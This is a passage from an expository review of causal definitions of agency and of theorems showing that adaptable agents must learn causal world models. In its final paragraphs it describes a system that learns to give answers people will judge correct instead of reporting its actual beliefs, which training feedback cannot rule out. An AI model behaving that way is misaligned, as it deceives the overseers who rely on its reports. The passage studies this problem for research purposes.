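The mechanism variables can reveal incentives that the ordinary diagram does not show. The recommender system discussed earlier earns reward for predicted clicks. If the prediction model learned from past users, a change in how posts alter people's opinions would change the predictions, and the system would then change its policy. The ordinary diagram is the same whether or not the model learned this way. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical criteria for incentives are reliable only when no arrows enter the mechanism variables of chance and utility nodes.

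### Thermostats and systems that have stopped learning

A thermostat turns on the heater when a room is cold. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, an ordinary thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold, so it is not an agent under this definition. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built it differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

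Kenton and colleagues treat trained systems the same way. They count the training process as an agent because training in a different environment would usually produce a different policy. Once training ends and the policy can no longer change, the system alone is generally not an agent, even if it plays chess or steers a robot as well as before. This will seem odd to anyone who thinks of agency as something a system has while it acts, but Kenton and colleagues regard it as an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

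The boundary is hard to draw for a system that adapts while it runs. A thermostat might check whether the room is getting warmer and reverse its signals if it is not. If the diagram leaves out these checks, the thermostat changes its policy after the rewiring and so counts as an agent under the definition. If the diagram includes them as observations, the thermostat follows one policy throughout ("reverse the signals if the room gets colder") and does not count as an agent.

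### Agents that depend on the description

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) raises a similar objection, using the example of a mouse that can see where the cheese is. It compares two models with the same causal structure, only one of which labels some of the variables as mechanisms. The procedure finds an agent only in the model with the labels, and Kenton and colleagues do not say what makes something a mechanism.

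The answer also depends on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself, and whether its readings are correct:

| Variables included | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | Blueprint | Correct reading |
| Thermometer, correct reading | Thermometer | Correct reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

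Each row is a reasonable description of someone designing a thermometer. But a thermometer does not decide anything, and it appears as a decision in the second row only because the model leaves out the designer's choice. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) goes further and argues that all agency is relative to a choice of frame, because a system may contain an agent under one set of causal variables but not under another that is equally plausible.

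Instead of a yes or no, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues measure how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a goal. Suppose the mouse that sees the cheese goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction from the goal gives a probability of 80% to going towards the cheese, and random guessing gives 50%. The score is the average difference in the logarithms of the probabilities:

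0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, as does one whose choice cannot affect whether it gets the cheese. This measure does not need labelled mechanisms and can apply to a system that has stopped learning. It still depends on the choice of variables, since any policy without randomness is perfectly goal-directed towards performing its own actions. It also describes behaviour only in the circumstances tested. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like Kenton's may be needed to tell a real goal from one that happens to fit the behaviour.

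*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* still uses interventions but defines an agent relative to a given utility. A mechanism variable is an agent if it responds rationally to that utility whatever the other mechanisms are. By this definition, anything, even a rock, is an agent relative to a constant utility, so a non-trivial agent must also behave differently in at least two settings.

This definition lets us ask whether a group is an agent at some level of description. In a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, citizens voted on how much their country should pollute. The researchers varied how much individual citizens gained from pollution, then tried to predict each country's pollution by treating the country as a single agent. Compared with predicting no change, this reduced the error by 95% when the voting system charged people for the costs their votes imposed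 on others, and by 89% when the median vote won. When one randomly chosen citizen decided, the error rose by 9%. So people choose the level of description, but their choice does not make every group behave as an agent at that level.

### Do agency and causation define each other?

All these definitions of an agent start from causation. To test whether the mouse is an agent, someone has to intervene on the ice and the cheese, and Kenton and colleagues assume that we already know how to measure and set every variable and mechanism. Agency theories of causation, such as Menzies and Price's, start from agency instead. If we combine the two, an agent is something that would act differently if its acts had different effects, and one thing causes another if an agent could use the first to bring about the second.

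The two definitions are circular if we use both to explain agency and causation in other terms, because they rely on similar ideas of an agent. Menzies and Price appeal to the experience of doing one thing in order to achieve another. Someone who presses a switch in order to light a room would normally stop pressing it if it no longer worked, which is almost exactly what Kenton and colleagues require. An agency theory that needed only something that acts might avoid the circle, since an ordinary thermostat changes the temperature of a room without being an agent in Kenton's sense.

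Nobody has to accept both, though. Kenton and colleagues define agency using Pearl's notion of an intervention, which does not mention agents, so their definition reduces agency to causation and leaves causation basic. Two papers from 2026 also start with causation and then turn to agency. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* first defines a causal relation as a cause together with a mechanism that transmits its influence. It rejects definitions based on manipulation because they cannot distinguish causes from equivalences. For example, changing the firing of some neurons also changes their average activity, but the firing doesn't cause the average. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* starts with two interacting systems that an observer has distinguished from each other, intervenes on them, and looks for agency in the pattern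 of influence between them.

To go in the other direction, we would need to describe agents without using causal notions. MacDermott and colleagues' measure concerns prediction, but to calculate it we have to know what would happen under policies the system does not follow, so it relies on causal knowledge too. Evans and colleagues' thermodynamic agent is a better candidate, but it has an actuator that does work on the world, and it is hard to explain what that means without saying that the actuator changes something.

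In his later work, Price avoids circularity because he does not try to define causation. He could even use Kenton's definition of an agent to say which creatures are agents.

The circularity is little problem in an experiment, for the reason Woodward gave about testing a drug. We can find out whether the mouse is an agent without already knowing whether it will adapt, as long as we know that we have changed the ice. The definition requires only that the mouse's policy change when the ice does, so the mouse doesn't need to have any beliefs about ice.

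## Whether an adaptable agent must learn a causal model

The mouse has time to relearn after each change to the ice, but a doctor who moves to a new ward may not. Suppose the patients there have all received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't try out decisions at random to find out which now work best. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) uses this example to illustrate a theorem. If an agent can choose well after every change of a certain kind, knowing only what the change was, then a causal model of its environment can be worked out from its choices.

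### What the theorem says

The theorem concerns causal influence diagrams with one decision and one utility node. The environment changes through *local interventions*, which alter a variable by a rule that depends only on its current value, such as fixing it at 1, adding 5 to it, or swapping yes and no. We can also mix interventions, such as fixing a variable at 1 with 20% probability and otherwise leaving it alone. Richens and Everitt use local interventions because we can describe them without knowing the causal graph. A change that made Y depend on X, however, would create a loop if Y already influenced X.

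A *policy oracle* is a function that takes a change σ and gives the policy π_σ that the agent would follow if it knew about that change. The *regret* of this policy is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy for the changed environment:

regret = max EU_σ(π) − EU_σ(π_σ),

where the maximum is over all policies π. The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The decision affects utility directly, but not by way of any other variable. This is usually true of predicting or classifying something, but not of steering a robot.
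- No single policy is best in every environment, so the agent has something to adapt to.
- The variables include all their common causes, although the agent need not observe them.

If an agent has an optimal policy for every mixture of local interventions, those policies determine all the arrows and probabilities among the variables that influence utility. This holds for almost all diagrams. The exceptions depend on exact coincidences, such as when a variable affects how widely utility varies but not its average.

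If the agent's regret is small instead of zero, we can still recover an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret. The method may miss weak arrows but does not add false ones. Richens and Everitt also prove conversely that an agent with an accurate causal model can work out a good policy for any of these changes and for any utility that depends on the variables in the model.

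### Reading probabilities off bets

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent can take a sure payment of 0.5 or bet on Y, which pays 1 if Y = 1 and nothing otherwise. It takes the sure payment. We now tell it that we will force Y to be 1 with probability q and otherwise leave Y alone. If p is the original probability that Y = 1, the bet is worth

q + (1 − q)p.

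We raise q until the agent switches to the bet. An optimal agent switches exactly when the two options are equally good, so if it switches at q = 0.2, then 0.2 + 0.8p = 0.5, and the true probability p is 0.375.

To find the arrows, we repeat the procedure while fixing other variables. In the smoking example, the agent bets on whether a randomly chosen person has heart disease. We change people's habits, then raise the probability q of giving the person heart disease from outside until the agent switches its bet. The table gives the value of q at which this happens, with the risk it implies in brackets.

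| Change | If exercise influences smoking | If smoking influences exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone smokes | 17% (40%) | 31% (28%) |
| Nobody smokes | 29% (30%) | 14% (42%) |
| Everyone exercises | 39% (18%) | 41% (15%) |

The laws of association are the same in both columns, but an optimal agent would bet differently.

We can also learn about variables that the bet does not mention. We first fix both habits and find that the risk is 20% for exercisers who smoke and 10% for exercisers who don't. We then make everyone exercise and leave smoking alone. If the switching point implies a risk of 18%, the share x of people who smoke satisfies 20x + 10(1 − x) = 18, so x is 80%. If it implies 15%, x is 50%, the same as in the whole population, so making people exercise has not changed how many smoke. The proof uses this method to work backwards from utility to its direct causes, then to their causes,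 and so on.

Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, where it had to find out which of two hidden yes-or-no variables influenced the other. The agents were simulated by a program that calculated the better of two decisions, but chose between them at random if the worse one was within the permitted regret. When the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the decisions, measured before the environment changed, the method recovered the correct graph about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

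They suggest that doctors' decisions could reveal causal relations in the same way. Suppose two diseases can be treated, but nobody can observe them directly. By curing one disease and watching how doctors change their use of a painkiller, we could work out whether that disease causes the other. But the method requires knowing what the doctors are trying to achieve, and the experiment does not show that real doctors or trained systems adapt well enough.

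### Agents that act over many steps

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the theorem to decisions that affect the environment. The related paper *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which affects traffic flow and other drivers' behavior. Ceriscioli and Mohan also give an algorithm that recovers the causal model from optimal policy oracles and can use the experimenter's existing causal knowledge. They demonstrate it with one agent and with several.

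Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goals instead. The agent sees the complete state s, takes an action a, and reaches a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. Suppose that for every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. We can then use its policy to calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

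|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For example, if an agent succeeds half as often as the best possible agent at goals with up to 101 subgoals, we can estimate a probability of 50% to within 10 percentage points. With 10,001 subgoals, we can estimate it to within one point.

The method again looks for a switching point. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door 30% of the time. We give the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

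- Press a red button, then push the door 100 times and have it open at most k times.
- Press a blue button, then push the door 100 times and have it open more than k times.

The robot has to commit by pressing a button before it pushes the door. If k is 10, a capable robot presses the blue button. As we raise k, the robot switches to red when k reaches about 30, so we can infer that a push opens the door roughly 30% of the time. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives the whole set of transition probabilities.

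Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. For goals with a depth setting of 100, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.156 for the agents with the least experience to 0.032 for those with the most. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply, but the method still worked well on average. Because these agents were built to learn a model and plan with it, the experiment shows that we can recover such a model from behaviour, but not that an agent built without one will acquire one.

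Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a similar result for agents that do well on average and may choose at random. If one bet wins 70% of the time and another wins 30%, an agent that picks the worse bet with probability w wins 0.7 − 0.4w of the time. To win at least 90% as often as an agent that always picks the better bet, it must pick the worse one no more than 17.5% of the time. Limits like this, averaged over many bets, are enough to estimate the transition probabilities.

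Short-sighted agents do not need such a model. If an agent only has to reach a goal on the next step, it needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely that action is to succeed. When all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are. Richens and colleagues prove that an optimal agent of this kind may reveal nothing about any transition probability. The bets on heart disease also take only one step, but changing the environment lets us compare many probabilities with the sure payment. In a fixed environment, we need goals that take more steps to make such comparisons.

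### The effects of one's own actions

An agent with a model of transition probabilities can predict what will follow each of its actions, but it can't tell from the model how other variables affect one another. The doctor with the trial results on fever and recovery can use them to decide whether to give the drug for any goal involving fever or recovery. But if a nurse starts cooling patients with ice packs, the doctor can't work out whether more of them will recover, because the trial does not show whether fever slows recovery.

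Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. In general, transition probabilities do not determine the direction of influence between two variables at the same moment. Nayebi proves that even exact knowledge of these probabilities does not settle counterfactual questions.

To interpret the transition probabilities causally, Nayebi must also assume that choosing an action has the same effect as an intervention on it. The assumption is reasonable for a robot pushing a door, but it fails in Newcomb's problem, where taking only one box is correlated with finding a million dollars in it but doesn't cause the money to be there. Without the assumption, the model describes only what tends to follow the agent's choices.

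This fits Ramsey's view that a deliberating agent can manage with probabilities for what will happen if it acts. Those probabilities may be enough in a fixed environment if the agent's goals depend only on what follows its own actions. The agent also needs to know what causes other things when something other than its own action changes them.

### Finding out what has changed

A policy oracle takes the change as an input, while a real agent often has to discover what has changed. The theorem still applies to an agent that adapts without being told, because such an agent could also do well if it were told about the change and ignored the information. But the theorem does not explain how the agent discovers the change.

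This is not always possible from observation alone. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, give the example of a fair coin that now lands heads 75% of the time. Something might be turning half of the tails into heads, or it might be turning all the tails into heads and half of the heads into tails. Both changes produce the same results. Their agent therefore keeps probabilities for the possible changes as well as for the state of the world, and they prove that a standard family of planning methods still works.

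Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, ask what such an agent must store in memory. Suppose a robot works in two buildings with identical-looking junctions. To reach the exit, it has to turn left in one building and right in the other. The robot cannot choose well at the junction unless it remembers enough about how it got there to tell which building it is in.

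They also calculate how different its memories must be. Let the right turn be worth 10 more than the wrong one, and suppose the robot always reaches the junction, where discounting for delay reduces values to 80%. If the robot's policy is within 1 of the best possible value in both buildings, then the probabilities of its memory states at the junction must differ by at least

1 − 2 × 1/(0.8 × 10) = 75%,

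on a scale where 0% means that they are identical and 100% means that they do not overlap.

A robot could satisfy this requirement without a causal model by remembering a single fact, such as the colour of the entrance. Yamin and colleagues can recover the effects of the robot's actions from its memory only by assuming that the memory is also good enough to predict how well the robot would do at a range of further goals that test its one-step predictions.

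### Whether the theorems presuppose causation

Cartwright argued that people need causal laws to tell effective strategies from ineffective ones. Richens and Everitt's theorem looks like a mathematical version of her argument. It is more general in that it applies to any sufficiently adaptable agent, regardless of how the agent learned or whether anyone designed it to reason about causes.

But the theorem does not prove to a follower of Russell that the world contains causes, because it assumes that the environment has a causal structure. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* states this assumption at the start of its argument. Richens and Everitt defend it by appealing to Reichenbach's principle that correlations have causal explanations. The correlation between water levels in Venice and the price of bread in London may be an exception, and someone who doubts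 that there are causes would not accept the principle anyway.

The changes the agent must adapt to are also causal, since they are interventions. Suppose we make everyone in a town smoke. The rate of heart disease will be 40% if exercise influences smoking and 28% if smoking influences exercise. If we instead move the non-smokers out, the rate will be 28% in both cases. An agent that had to adapt only to changes in who is selected, like this one, could rely entirely on laws of association. Richens and Everitt say that these changes are not naturally represented as interventions, and their theorem does not require agents to adapt to them.

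A follower of Russell might try to describe the changes without causal language by labelling them with something like Dawid's regime indicators. But we would still have to explain which label applies to each change. To distinguish making people smoke from moving non-smokers away, we have to say how the town came to be full of smokers.

One could object that the theorem is then almost trivial, because an agent that responds correctly to every intervention must know what interventions do. Richens and colleagues come close to conceding this when they warn that assuming an agent performs well under interventions is "tantamount to assuming the agent has a causal world model".

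Richens and Everitt nevertheless have good reason to find it surprising that an agent's choices reveal how hidden variables influence one another. To choose well, the agent only has to know which option has the higher expected utility after each change, and the experimenter only sees which option it picks. If we grant that there is causal information to have, the theorem shows that good decisions require more of it than one might expect.

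Richens and Everitt's theorem also sets a standard no actual agent meets, since nobody chooses well after every intervention on every relevant variable. They expect an agent that can handle fewer changes to reveal part of the causal model. This is plausible and would fit what we know about doctors, who can adapt to many new treatments without understanding everything that affects their patients.

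### Models inside the agent

A perfectly adaptable agent need not contain anything that looks like a causal graph. The theorem shows that someone who knew the agent's policy for every change could calculate the graph. A very large table listing the best decision for each of a million changes would let us calculate a good approximation of the graph, even if the table had no entry for "smoking influences exercise". Richens and colleagues likewise say that their own result proves that a policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model, not that the agent uses a model to plan.

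Richens and colleagues contrast their result with older theorems, such as Savage's, which show that anyone whose choices obey certain rules acts *as if* they had particular beliefs and utilities. Those beliefs may be false. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent succeeds, rather than that it is rational, so the probabilities they recover have to be approximately true. If we assumed only that an agent chose well according to its own model, the same method would recover that model, including any mistakes.

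To find out whether an agent represents its environment internally, researchers have to look inside it. Richens and Everitt discuss a language model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When researchers found a representation of the board inside it and altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions unlike those in training. This is good evidence that the language model used this representation, though a representation of the current position is not a model of how moves change it.

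An agent can also have information that we can't get by asking it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* defines an agent as a policy oracle, as Richens and Everitt do, and considers a system that answers questions about the weather from a set of measurements. If a capable system knows that the wind gauge has jammed, it infers the wind from the other measurements instead. It may also have a good idea of whether the sun was shining, which its developers can't check.

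During training, developers can reward only answers they can evaluate. A system that reports what it believes may earn the same rewards as one that predicts which answers people will judge correct. The paper proves that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee the honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. Bets like those on heart disease might reveal what the system believes about sunshine without us asking it. But we would have to know what the system was trying to achieve and how it would act if someone changed the sunshine.
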